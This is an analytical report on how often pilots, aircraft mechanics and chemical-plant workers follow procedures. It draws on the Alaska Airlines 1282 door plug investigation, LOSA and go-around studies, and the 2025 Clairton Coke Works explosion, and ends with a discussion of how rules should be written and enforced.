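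On 6 September a mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit recorded that they had replaced all five rivets. Boeing's inspectors found that someone had "just painted over" them. The mechanic later said he had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then argued that the damage was acceptable, but Boeing disagreed. The aircraft kept moving down the line with the repair outstanding. Boeing calls such unfinished work "traveled work".

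To replace the rivets, someone had to open the plug and take out the four bolts that secured it. Boeing allowed only its own door team to do this. On Sunday 17 September, staff raised the delay with senior managers. Someone wrote in the log used to track the problem, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." A manager found that nobody on duty could open a plug and decided the job would have to wait until the working week.

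At seven the next morning, according to the log, the door manager said that the "door is being opened by mechanic". Five members of the door team, including the manager and a team leader, signed in at the aircraft that morning. The team leader told investigators that the manager had asked him to open a "mid door". He said he had replied that a plug needed special tools, which he did not have, and that he had never opened one. By late morning the plug was open, and nobody had created a removal record.

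The mechanic who usually did this job had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, but he was on leave that day and the next. Investigators interviewed four other members of the door team, who had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. Nobody who gave a statement said they knew who had opened this one. The door manager said he did not remember asking for it to be opened. Boeing kept its factory video for only 30 days, so the recordings were gone by the time of the accident.

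After the repair, somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no door team members were on shift. Boeing's head of quality at first believed that the crew who prepare aircraft to go outside had closed it, but later agreed that the interviews did not show this. At about 6.39 pm, one worker sent another a photograph of the area while they discussed refitting the interior. It shows the plug closed with three of the four bolts missing and the position of the fourth hidden.

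Workers finished installing the wall panels that day, which hid the plug. On 20 September a Boeing inspector signed off the original check of the structure. She told investigators that she had checked that every step of the rivet repair was signed, but had not looked at the aircraft. Two weeks earlier, Boeing's inspectors had caught a false entry by comparing the record with the aircraft. This time the entries about the rivets were correct, but none of them covered the bolts.

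### Flight 1282

The plug has 12 fittings around its edge that rest against the inside of the door frame and stop it from moving outwards. It can come out only after sliding up far enough to clear them, and the bolts prevent that. Boeing's engineers later calculated that either lower bolt alone would have held the plug, as would the two upper bolts together.

Alaska Airlines took delivery of the aircraft on 31 October 2023, and it had made 154 flights by the time of the accident. The NTSB concluded that ordinary vibration and flexing had gradually moved the plug up, leaving parallel lines of dirt and grease. The gap beneath it widened by about half an inch at most, which a pilot walking round the aircraft would not readily have noticed. A pressurisation warning light had come on during four earlier flights, two of them in the two days before the accident, but investigators found no link to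 the plug and thought a faulty microchip was the likely cause.

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, the plug blew out at 14,830 feet. The cockpit door burst open and struck a flight attendant. She and seven passengers had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty because the people booked in them had arrived late at the airport.

The captain had last practised a rapid loss of pressure in a simulator in 2007, but both pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. They did the first two steps of the emergency procedure from memory. The quick checklist had blown out of its holder, so the first officer read the remaining steps from the handbook. They landed safely about 14 minutes after losing the plug.

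The pilots did not follow every procedure. Neither of them completed the steps to switch the microphones back after taking off their masks, and they could not hear each other over the noise in their headsets. The airline's manual required cutting power to the voice recorder after landing if possible, but nobody did so in time, and the recording of the flight was lost. The NTSB still judged that the pilots had handled the emergency well.

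### Why nobody created the record

The NTSB partly blames Boeing's removal procedure. It ran to more than 50 pages, linked to several other instructions and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive said Boeing kept adding clarifications when people failed to follow the procedure, which made it more complicated. A worker who struggles with such a document may wrongly conclude that no record is needed.

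That is plausible, but nobody knows who opened the plug or whether they consulted the procedure. Confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All the door team members interviewed had created removal records before. Even the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one, and someone had written the requirement plainly in the log the evening before.

Boeing also had records of 62 earlier plug openings or removals on 28 aircraft, but these would not include any that nobody had reported. After the accident, however, operators inspected almost all of the 171 aircraft covered by an FAA order and found the bolts in place on every one, so what happened at Renton that week was probably unusual.

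Inexperience may explain more. Boeing had cut production after two fatal 737 MAX crashes and again during the pandemic, and had lost many experienced workers. From 2022 it hired quickly, often people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 to 30 per cent.

New door mechanics learned mostly by working beside experienced ones. Boeing had no list of tasks they had to master and no record of what each had learned. This method works reasonably well for jobs that come up on every aircraft, but workers at Renton had opened or removed plugs on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and September 2023. The factory was building at least 30 aircraft a month, so a new mechanic could easily spend two years there without seeing it done. Pilots also face situations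 that rarely occur in flight, but they can practise them in simulators and have a handbook within reach.

### The warnings that came earlier

Boeing and the FAA already knew that workers were having trouble with removals. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing reported nine compliance cases involving the removal procedure, and the FAA raised seven more. One case involved a wing panel that came off in flight. Boeing's internal audits repeatedly found parts that workers had removed without authorisation. Boeing sent employees 12 alerts about the procedure between 2020 and 2023, including a July 2023 reminder to document removals, sent less than two months before someone opened the plug. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective measures, but the problem continued.

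A safety management system, an organisation's formal arrangement for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work, is supposed to catch this kind of pattern. Boeing agreed to create one in a 2015 settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification failures, and began operating it in 2021. Boeing opened a risk review of removals in June 2023 but had not finished it when the accident happened. It never assessed the risk of relying on a less experienced workforce. Investigators interviewed 15 people from the production line, including managers and contractors, and none could explain what the safety management system was.

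The FAA had five inspectors assigned to 737 production. In the year to September 2023, its audits recorded 68 alleged breaches at Renton, but none specifically mentioned the removal procedure. The FAA was handling cases about that procedure then, but its tools for planning audits evidently did not properly account for them. It normally destroyed compliance records five years after closing a case, which made a problem dating to 2013 harder to see. Its inspectors did not review Boeing's safety management system, because the system was voluntary and the FAA had no guidance for overseeing it.

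The NTSB found that the probable cause of the plug's loss was "Boeing Commercial Airplanes' failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight", which factory workers needed to "consistently and correctly comply with its parts removal process". It also found that the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance and audit planning activities" contributed, because they had not made Boeing fix the "repetitive and systemic" problems.

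The NTSB had blamed the Northwest 255 crash on the crew. In both accidents someone left out a required step, but investigators never learned who did so at Renton. A comparison of pilots and factory workers based on official causes would therefore count Northwest 255 as a crew failure and the door plug accident as a management failure.

### What Boeing and the FAA changed

NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists 19 new recommendations, 11 for the FAA and eight for Boeing. Boeing had already revised the removal procedure again in June 2024 and added training on it. Its computer system now lets only people who have completed that training start a removal record. This should produce better records, but a mechanic without the training who needs a record must find someone else to create it, which adds a reason to do the work without one.

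New door team members must now watch each task on a set list, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. If the list includes opening a plug, trainees would have to practise on plugs that did not need opening, because the whole factory opened plugs so rarely before the accident that ten openings would have taken almost three years.

Boeing also stopped moving 737s to the next position with certain important jobs unfinished, unless managers assess the risk and plan how to control it. Boeing and Spirit designed extra devices that would hold the plug even without its bolts. Workers would not be able to fit the wall panels until they had engaged these devices, and cords would keep removed bolts hanging in view. Such mistake-proofing does not depend on anyone remembering the paperwork. The design was complete by May 2025 but still needed certification, and Boeing expected to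 start fitting it to new aircraft in 2026.

After the accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production. It increased its presence at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Kansas, and began hiring more than 15 additional inspectors. In April 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, but Boeing has until May 2027 to comply. After a separate government audit found similar weaknesses in the FAA's oversight, the agency set target dates for its reforms from September 2025 to March 2028. At the end of 2026, some of the most important deadlines are still to come.

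### The removal record and the cockpit checklist

When a pilot misses one item on a checklist, the other items remain, and the second pilot may still notice the mistake. At Renton, one missing record eliminated almost every later check. The record would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and required an inspector to confirm them. Without it, the computer still showed that the plug had been installed and had passed inspection.

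When workers paused the structural check on 1 September, they should have marked each step to be repeated around the repair, but they left only the final step open. The NTSB thinks that a second look for faults such as open holes might have revealed the missing bolts. Two members of its board also doubted that the problem was confined to one record. Michael Graham was sceptical that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if workers had followed procedure for this removal. Jennifer Homendy, the chairwoman, says in the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the same weaknesses could have led to other defects and perhaps other accidents.

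The flap item on a checklist comes up before every take-off, whether or not anyone has touched the flaps, but Boeing would have inspected the bolts only if the person who removed them had reported removing them. The fuselage arrived with the plug already fitted, so the door team's routine work covered only the outside. In November 2024 the FAA approved new Boeing instructions that require workers to check the plug bolts on every new aircraft that has them, even if nobody has reported opening a plug.

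## How often procedures are followed in cockpits, hangars and plants

Accident reports explain how particular deviations happened, but they reveal little about how often people deviate when nothing goes wrong. Researchers can estimate that by watching people work, asking them, or analysing recorded flight data. Their deviation rates range from less than 1 per cent to 97 per cent, largely because the studies count different things.

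### Line operations safety audits

In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary airline flights. The observer records the crew's errors, any threats, such as a thunderstorm or a confusing instruction from a controller, and how the crew deals with both. The method began in the 1990s, when researchers from the University of Texas put observers on 480 Delta Air Lines flights to see whether pilots used what they had learned in crew resource management training.

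The results are useful only if pilots behave much as they would without an observer. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, define the method by ten characteristics, several of which help win pilots' trust. Crews can decline to take part, and management and the pilots' association jointly sponsor the audit. The records are anonymous, and the airline cannot use them to punish anyone.

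*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines, presented by James Klinect, who heads the company that collects them. Observers recorded at least one violation, termed "intentional noncompliance" in LOSA, on 49 per cent of flights. Common examples were running a checklist from memory and omitting altitude calls. In a less typical case, a controller told a Boeing 777 crew to keep to 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that they could comply with the rule that the aircraft be stable by 1,500 feet, and never informed the controller.

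Observers have to infer whether a crew meant to break a procedure. Some crews openly discuss doing so. In other cases, observers treat repetition as a sign of intent, and they record a single intentional error if a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of flight. This is reasonable but fallible, because a pilot who has lost the habit of making the call will also miss it every time.

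Flights without a violation averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one violation and 7.5 on flights with two or more. All three groups faced about the same number of threats, so harder flights probably do not explain the difference. But this does not prove that breaking one rule leads to other mistakes, since a careless crew would commit more violations and more errors, and a strict observer would record more of both.

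The number of errors recorded seems to depend heavily on how strict the observer is. LOSA observers noted a checklist error on 26 per cent of flights, whereas Berman recorded an average of more than three per flight on the 60 flights he observed, probably because he wrote down things that most LOSA observers let pass.

### Unstable approaches that end in a landing

For a few rules, the aircraft's recorders can replace the observer. One such rule requires a crew to abandon an unstabilised approach and climb away, which is called a go-around. Analysts can compare the recorded speed, flight path and rate of descent with fixed criteria on every flight.

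Crews seldom go around when an approach is unstable. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only around 3 per cent of those end in a go-around. *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a study by CAST, a joint body of the US aviation industry and government, used flight data and safety reports from 2015 to 2018. It also reports a go-around rate of 3 per cent, and 16 per cent for the worst, or "egregious", cases. CAST's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) gives slightly higher rates, just under 5 per cent and 18 per cent, though most of its text dates from December 2022.

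The newest evidence shows no great improvement. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a column in an aviation news outlet, still puts the compliance rate at 3 to 5 per cent. In August 2026 the British regulator warned in a safety notice, UK CAA's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), that crews are continuing more unstable approaches to a landing than before, but the notice gives no compliance rate.

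Not all of these landings are violations. CAST applied its own criteria to all the airlines, and some approaches that failed them may have met the airline's own rules. A captain may also continue if going around would be more dangerous, but the UK CAA expects a specific hazard to justify this, and such hazards are surely too rare to explain 95 per cent or more of cases.

Some crews do not realise that the rule applies. *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*, a report by the Australian accident investigator ATSB, describes an Embraer jet that was too high, too fast and descending too quickly at 1,000 feet. The pilots could see the ground by then and wrongly believed this allowed them to continue to 500 feet. At 500 feet they judged that they were stable, although they were still too fast and did not know that one of them had selected the wrong flap setting. They corrected the flaps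 and landed without trouble.

In the LOSA archive, 87 per cent of crews on unstable approaches landed uneventfully, 3 per cent went around, and 10 per cent landed long, short or well off the centre of the runway. But the UK CAA calculates from 2024 and 2025 data that a continued unstable approach is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard landing, a landing far down the runway, or a tail strike.

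Pilots in the Flight Safety Foundation's research said that when they ignored the policy, management did not respond. Airline managers were rather reluctant to take part in the research, which the researchers attributed to discomfort about enforcing a policy they knew few pilots followed. CAST found that compliance varied considerably between airlines but did not have enough data to explain why.

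An airline can also change its compliance rate by rewriting the rule. Air Canada's slides *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describe how the airline kept 500 feet as the height by which an approach should be stable, but lowered to 200 feet the height at which pilots must go around if it is still unstable. The rate of unstable approaches that pilots continued to landing then fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36, a drop of about two-thirds, although the slides give it as 74 per cent. Part of the fall must come from the new definition, since an approach that becomes stable at 300 feet no longer counts. But aircraft were also well above the correct flight path less often, so the flying itself probably improved.

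### What mechanics report

Observers can also work in hangars. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Air France trained 26 people who completed 186 observations of maintenance work at its two Paris airports in two and a half months. But airlines use observers less in hangars than in cockpits. Key and colleagues say this is because the observer has to follow a mechanic who is collecting tools, parts and documents, which is hard to do unobtrusively, and because a programme can take around 125 hours.

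*Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations* (McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of technicians at four firms working under European rules. As the technicians finished a job, researchers asked whether they had consulted the official procedure, whether they had followed it and, if not, why not. Of the 286 who answered, 34 per cent said they had not followed it. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45 per cent) or a quicker one (43 per cent).

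Asking technicians about the job they had just finished was a good choice, because they did not have to remember or average over months of work. They may still have hidden some deviations, and they could not report steps they did not realize they had forgotten.

At the four firms, 30, 36, 37 and 47 per cent of technicians had not followed the procedure, and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet a separate survey of 622 staff found clear differences between all four in safety climate, or how employees see their organisation's approach to safety. The rate was 37 per cent at one firm even though it had its own internal safety standard and auditors who followed jobs from start to finish.

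McDonald and colleagues infer that technicians share a professional culture largely independent of their employer. Technicians felt responsible for the safety of the aircraft and treated procedures as an aid to ensuring it. Managers expected them to follow procedures exactly, though many admitted that this would cause huge delays.

The survey does not show that the firms were alike. It covered an average of about 70 technicians per firm, so each percentage is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, and the survey could easily have missed a true gap of 15 points. Staff at the firm with the 47 per cent rate also had the most negative attitudes to safety, which may be a coincidence.

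### What chemical workers report

Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, interviewed 26 workers who used procedures every day at a chemical site in the southern United States. They also interviewed 13 administrators, such as technical advisers and logistics leaders, at several of the company's sites. Both groups estimated how often workers deviated by not using the procedure or by not following it exactly.

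On average, the workers put their own rate at 30.8 per cent and the administrators put it at 19.8 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. With so few people and such a wide spread, the workers' true average could plausibly be between about 17 and 44 per cent, and chance alone could explain the gap between the two groups.

The difference in the administrators' sources is more informative. Three relied on internal error reports, and their estimates averaged only 5 per cent. Error reports include only what somebody noticed and chose to write down. One worker, for example, described inspecting a rail car in a more convenient order than the procedure required. Nobody is likely to report that if the car is loaded safely.

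None of the workers mentioned deviating by accident, although five administrators thought this happened. The workers were probably describing only deliberate deviations, so deviations overall may be more common than they estimated.

| Workplace | Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Werfelman | Flights on which an observer saw at least one violation | 49% |
| Cockpit | CAST | Unstable approaches that ended in a go-around | 3% |
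| Hangar | McDonald and colleagues | Technicians who had not followed the procedure for the job just finished | 34% |
| Chemical plant | Mendoza and colleagues | Workers' average estimate of how often they deviate | 30.8% |
| Chemical plant | Mendoza and colleagues | Administrators' average estimate of how often workers deviate | 19.8% |

None of these figures comes from an assembly plant, and the chemical site is a poor substitute for one. Nearly half of its workers said they deviated more on frequent tasks because they knew them so well, so a car worker who repeats one short job all day might deviate more often than they do. But an assembly line also gives workers less freedom to change the order of the steps, so they might equally deviate less often.

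### One per cent of steps or a third of tasks

Deviation rates per step and per task are not directly comparable. If a worker misses each step of a 40-step task 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. About 33 per cent of tasks therefore contain at least one deviation. In this example, comparing the per-step rate for pilots with the per-task rate for mechanics would make the pilots look about 30 times better even if both groups behaved identically.

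Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a deviation. At the same rate of 1 per cent per step, about 10 per cent of 10-step tasks would contain one, and about 63 per cent of 100-step tasks. An airline flight involves far more steps than most maintenance jobs, so crews can average 15 deviations per flight even though Dismukes and Berman estimate that they deviate in well under 1 per cent of their opportunities.

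In real work, missed steps are not independent. A mechanic who does a job differently may depart from eight steps at once, then follow the procedure perfectly on the next job. The worker in the example above misses an average of 0.4 steps per task, but if those misses always came eight at a time, only 5 per cent of tasks would contain any. Converting a rate per step into a rate per task therefore requires knowing how the deviations cluster.

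The go-around figures also depend on the denominator. Crews go around after about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, which is very poor compliance. But if only 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, crews either fly a stable approach or go around about 96 per cent of the time. An airline could honestly quote either figure, but the lower one is a better measure of adherence because it covers only the approaches where the rule required crews to do something they would not otherwise have done.

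### What accident counts can prove

Key and colleagues report that deviations from procedure were involved in 40.5 to 87 per cent of maintenance-related events. Whether this is strong evidence that deviations are dangerous depends on how common they are when nothing goes wrong.

McDonald and colleagues' survey suggests that about a third of tasks involve a deviation from procedure. The odds of a deviation in an uneventful task would then be 0.5. If 40.5 per cent of events involve a deviation, the odds are 0.68, about 1.4 times as high. If 87 per cent do, the odds are 6.7, about 13 times as high. An odds ratio of 13 would be alarming, but a ratio of 1.4 would mean that deviations are only slightly more common in events than in ordinary work.

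This calculation is only an illustration, because the survey and the event databases cover different firms, countries and years. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Using the 47 per cent rate from the worst of the four firms reduces the lower ratio to about 0.8, which would mean that deviations are less common in events than in ordinary work.

The two sources may use different units. McDonald and colleagues asked about one task, but an investigator tracing a fault may look at several. If each of three tasks has a one-in-three chance of containing a deviation, 70 per cent of investigations would find at least one even if deviations were harmless. With five tasks the figure is 87 per cent, the top of the range. But the event figures are supposed to include only deviations that contributed to the outcome, while the survey included all deviations. That would make the true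 ratio higher than the calculation suggests.

The evidence on unstable approaches is much stronger, because flight data show how common they are among all approaches. The UK CAA cites older Flight Safety Foundation research in which unstable approaches were a factor in 66 per cent of approach and landing accidents. Only about 4 per cent of all approaches are unstable, which gives an odds ratio of about 47. The two figures come from different periods and perhaps use different definitions, but those differences would have to be enormous to account for the whole association.

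Accident shares are even less useful for judging which workers are more compliant. McKenna (2021), in *Confronting the Challenge of Failing to Follow Procedures*, reports a Boeing analysis of accidents that destroyed an aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. Maintenance was a primary cause of only 3 to 4 per cent of these accidents, and flight crew actions were a primary cause of more than 60 per cent. Pilots are at the controls when most accidents happen, whereas other people have a chance to catch a mechanic's mistake before the aircraft flies, so these shares don't show that mechanics follow procedures far better than pilots.

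McKenna also cites the International Air Transport Association, which found weaknesses in maintenance procedures and checking behind 11 per cent of airline accidents from 2016 to 2020. That is far below Key and colleagues' range, but the two do not conflict because the association's figure is a share of all accidents, most of which had little to do with maintenance.

### Whether aviation does better

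The mechanics and the chemical workers are the fairest comparison available, since both groups reported on their own work. Their rates, 34 and 30.8 per cent respectively, are practically the same given how uncertain both are. If aviation's rules and reputation made everyone in the industry more compliant, the mechanics should have done noticeably better.

Pilots may still do better than either group. Observers saw a violation on 49 per cent of flights, but a flight includes many procedures. If a flight is equivalent to ten maintenance tasks, and violations fall on them at random, the rate is only about 7 per cent per task. Most of the mechanics' deviations also seem to have been deliberate, so the two rates cover broadly similar behaviour. With Berman's stricter count of 15 deviations per flight, however, a flight would have to count as more than 37 tasks for pilots to have a lower rate than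 mechanics. Many of the deviations he recorded were so small that a mechanic would never have thought to mention them. The result depends on the unit and the observer, so these studies cannot establish that pilots are more compliant, although that is plausible for routine steps.

Pilots complete nearly all of their checklist items, but they land from about 97 per cent of unstable approaches, when the rules call for a go-around. A checklist item takes a few seconds, while a go-around means giving up a landing that is nearly finished and usually turns out fine. A fair comparison of pilots and factory workers would need observers who applied one standard to both, counted every opportunity to deviate, and included rules that are inconvenient to follow.

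## How procedures are written, revised and made workable

Aircraft technicians told McDonald and colleagues that there was an easier or quicker way than the procedure. Some of them were probably cutting corners, but others may have known something about the job that the procedure's writer did not. An organisation needs a way to find out which.

### From the manufacturer to the cockpit

An airline adapts the manufacturer's flight-deck procedures, the FAA reviews them, and instructors teach them to the crews. The airline then learns how the procedures work in practice from pilots' safety reports, recorded flight data and observers in the spare cockpit seat. These steps don't guarantee that a revision will be an improvement. The FAA approved the removal of the flaps item from Northwest's before-take-off checklist eight months before the Detroit crash.

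Manufacturers and regulators can issue an urgent correction within days. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November telling crews how to respond, and the next day the FAA ordered airlines to add the procedure to their flight manuals within three days. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX still crashed the following March. Its crew switched off the electric trim, as the bulletin instructed, but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They were flying far too fast, which made the wheel harder to turn. They later switched the electric trim back on, against the instructions.

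Section 121.557 of the US airline rules lets a captain deviate from prescribed procedures, as far as safety requires, in an emergency that calls for an immediate decision. The captain must send in a written report afterwards, so the airline and the FAA hear about a situation that the procedure may not have fitted.

### From the engineer's desk to the plant floor

In a refinery or chemical plant, an engineer or contractor often writes the procedure, managers approve it, and operators learn it in training. Operators who find a mistake usually have to report it back up the same chain. Peres, Smith and Sasangohar (2020), in *Worker-centered investigation of issues with procedural systems*, interviewed 20 workers from the US Gulf Coast. They recruited through a staffing agency because companies that let researchers on site tend to be already trying to improve their procedures.

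Of the 17 workers who described how to change a procedure, 13 said they would start with a supervisor or manager. Many mentioned "redlining", or marking corrections on a copy for others to review. One worker described the remaining steps: the chain of command approves the change, the safety department gets involved, management signs it off, and a document controller files the new version. Each review can delay the correction, but the reviews are useful because an operator who corrects one step may not know that another unit depends on it.

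Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating written procedures in process safety*, interviewed 72 workers at nine sites in several countries, mostly refineries, chemical plants and drilling operations. Workers said that changing a procedure took from a few days to three years. One had written four procedures and waited almost a year for approval. Seven people signed them off, and by then, the worker said, "it's not what I wrote".

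About a third of the workers described people deliberately leaving faulty procedures uncorrected because they were unsure how to get them changed or thought practical experience mattered more. US process safety rules require companies to certify every year that their procedures are current and accurate, but this certification is unreliable if operators who know about mistakes have stopped reporting them.

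Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", the task as managers and procedure writers picture it, from "work as done", the task as workers carry it out. The gap between them is one reason the administrators interviewed by Mendoza and colleagues gave a lower estimate of the deviation rate than the workers did. Mendoza, Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in a related paper, *One Procedure Change Process, Two Interpretations*, this time in views of how a large petrochemical company corrected its procedures. Administrators considered the process transparent and accessible, while the people using the procedures considered it opaque and futile. If those users therefore make few complaints, administrators may conclude that the procedures are fine.

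Procedures also tend to grow. Workers at two of the sites Sasangohar and colleagues studied said that procedures were "written in blood", meaning that companies wrote or changed them after something went wrong. Few people then went back to remove old instructions. One worker thought a 50-page procedure could be 10 pages. Hale, Borys and Adams argue convincingly in *Safety regulation* that this happens because investigators tend to see a gap in the rules when an accident happens without anyone breaking one, and someone then fills the gap with a more detailed rule. Boeing's removal procedure grew in much the same way after people failed to follow it.

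Hale and colleagues describe a nine-step cycle for managing rules that includes redesigning or scrapping bad or unnecessary ones. They want users to help judge how well a rule works, and then to help redesign, write and test it. Users notice problems that people in an office can't see. Several of the workers Sasangohar and colleagues interviewed said rain and wind made paper procedures hard to use outdoors. One described taking off a bulky protective glove and forgetting to put it back on.

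### Clairton Coke Works

Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, bakes coal into coke, a fuel for blast furnaces. The coal gives off a toxic, flammable gas, some of which the plant cleans and burns to heat the ovens. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026) traces an explosion there on 11 August 2025 to a valve on the pipe that supplied gas to Battery 13, one of the plant's rows of ovens.

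The valve shut off the gas by lowering two parallel gates. Residue from the gas collected in the valve seats, the surfaces the gates seal against, and sometimes stopped valves like this from closing fully. Crews then had to cancel or extend maintenance jobs because they could not clear the gas from the pipe. U.S. Steel had a written procedure for "exercising" valves, which means closing and reopening them to check that they work. It allowed steam at up to 10 pounds per square inch but gave no instructions for cleaning the seats. Steam did not always remove the residue, so workers had been washing the seats with pressurised water for at least three years.

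Managers knew about the practice, but nobody at U.S. Steel had analysed the hazards. Managers had approved a separate procedure for cutting off a battery's gas, which listed high-pressure water as a way to deal with valve problems but did not explain how to use it.

In July 2025, U.S. Steel found a crack in another valve further along the pipe. Nine employees and three contractors met on 28 July to approve a step-by-step plan for shutting off the gas and replacing the cracked valve on 19 August. The plan did not include exercising or washing the Battery 13 valve, and none of the people who later washed it were at the meeting.

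On 11 August a supervisor, described to investigators as the plant's "water washing expert", decided to check that the valve would close in time for the repair. MPW, an industrial cleaning contractor, brought a pump truck. Its workers completed a hazard analysis that day. The analysis covered their usual tasks, such as water blasting and vacuuming, but not the danger of bursting a gas valve.

At 10.35 am workers connected a hose to a port at the bottom of the valve, between the two gates. They pumped in water while raising and lowering the gates. The water could drain along the pipe while the gates were open, but it was trapped once they were closed or nearly closed. The cast-iron valve dated from 1953 and was designed for 50 pounds per square inch. The pump could produce far more, and nobody had fitted a pressure gauge. The gates jammed, and three or four people were pulling on the wrench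 to raise them when the valve burst.

Gas escaped through the crack and exploded at 10.47. The explosion killed two employees and injured 11 people, five of them seriously. Only about 19 pounds of gas had escaped, but the two employees who died were in or near control rooms less than 20 feet above the pipe, in buildings that could not withstand a blast. The CSB concludes that stronger or more distant buildings could have prevented the deaths or made the injuries less severe.

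Following procedures could not protect the workers at U.S. Steel, because they had no adequate procedure to follow. The company's documents mentioned high-pressure water but did not warn against closing the gates while the pump was running. If the crew had used only low-pressure steam, the valve would probably have survived, but they might have been unable to close it and had no approved way to clean it. *Performance Analysis Technique* (Ashraf, 2026) notes more generally that rigid adherence to procedures can sometimes prevent people from completing a task.

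In a U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) news release, board member Sylvia Johnson blamed the accident on "workers routinely performing a task incorrectly over a period of years". This is rather harsh on the workers, because their employer had never written down the correct way to do the task. Johnson also said, however, that companies must provide procedures and training for dangerous tasks.

The CSB concludes that a written procedure would have prevented the explosion, but only a good one would have done so. If someone had just written down what crews usually did, the procedure might have included the dangerous step, and a manager might have approved it. NFPA 56, a US fire-safety standard for cleaning flammable gas pipes, therefore requires an independent review of the hazards in each step after the procedure is written. The CSB recommends that U.S. Steel do this review with the workers who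 will do the job. It also recommends protection against excess pressure, which could prevent damage to the valve even if someone closed the gates at the wrong moment.

### Two views of rules

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of safety rules. In the first, experts work out the best way to do a job and everyone else should follow it, so managers should suppress violations. In the second, rules are resources that skilled people adapt to circumstances, and knowing how to adapt them is much of their competence.

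The best argument for enforcement is that a procedure's writer may know about dangers that workers cannot learn from experience. Suppose a shortcut causes an accident once in every 10,000 uses. A worker who takes it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never having an accident, and will reasonably come to believe it is safe. An engineer who has tested the equipment or studied accidents across the industry may know about the risk.

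Strict rules also help when people have little time to decide or need to predict what others will do. Hale and colleagues give the example of which side of the road to drive on, where leaving the choice to each driver would be disastrous. AMSJ's *Rules*, a blog post from a mining-safety journal, reports the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins's argument that industry has moved too far from rule compliance towards risk management, and that workers need the simplicity of rules.

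However, this argument assumes that the rules are good. Staff at a coke factory gave Peter Mascini reasons for breaking safety rules that cast doubt on that assumption. Even a good rule has exceptions, and Hale and colleagues argue that the more precisely a rule specifies an action, the more exceptions it will have. In a "work-to-rule" protest, employees slow an organisation down by doing exactly what its rules require. If this stops the work getting done, the organisation normally depends on people breaking the rules.

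*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) makes the strongest case for treating procedures as resources. An aircraft mechanic may have half an hour to fix several faults before the next flight, far from the airline's main base and without the right parts or tools. Supervisors see the mechanic's signature as proof that the mechanic followed the procedures, while mechanics see it as proof that they got the job done despite the obstacles. Managers may praise the mechanics who are best at this without realising how they do it.

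Dekker argues that people in unexpected situations face a "double bind". If things go wrong, others will blame them either for inflexibly following a procedure that did not fit or for breaking the rules by adapting it. More pressure to comply may only make them wait longer before adapting, when time is already short.

Dekker's main example is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after an onboard fire, killing all 229 people. Relying on a newspaper report, he describes a co-pilot who wanted to descend quickly and a captain who insisted on working through the checklists. But Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in March 2003, after Dekker had finished his paper, that the crew could not have landed safely in the time available even if they had started for the airport when they first smelled smoke. The double bind Dekker describes is real, but this crew probably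 could not have saved the aircraft by departing from the checklists.

Clairton shows that adapting a procedure can also be dangerous. Workers there had found their own solution to a problem that the written procedure did not solve, and it burst the valve. Dekker accepts that giving people more freedom without the skill to use it can cause more failures. He recommends teaching them when and how to adapt, but admits that nobody yet knows how best to do this. One promising idea is to decide in advance which tasks overloaded pilots should drop first, and to train them to do so.

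Another difficulty is that successful adaptations leave little trace. Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026), in *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, point out that safety researchers have detailed categories for human failure but no comparable ones for success. An organisation that records only failures will find it hard to judge whether adapting a procedure is usually wise.

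In a companion paper, *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys propose combining the two views. They want workers to help write the rules and, more importantly, to keep them up to date through regular discussions with supervisors, who would pass problems on to technical, safety and legal experts. They present this as a framework that still needs testing.

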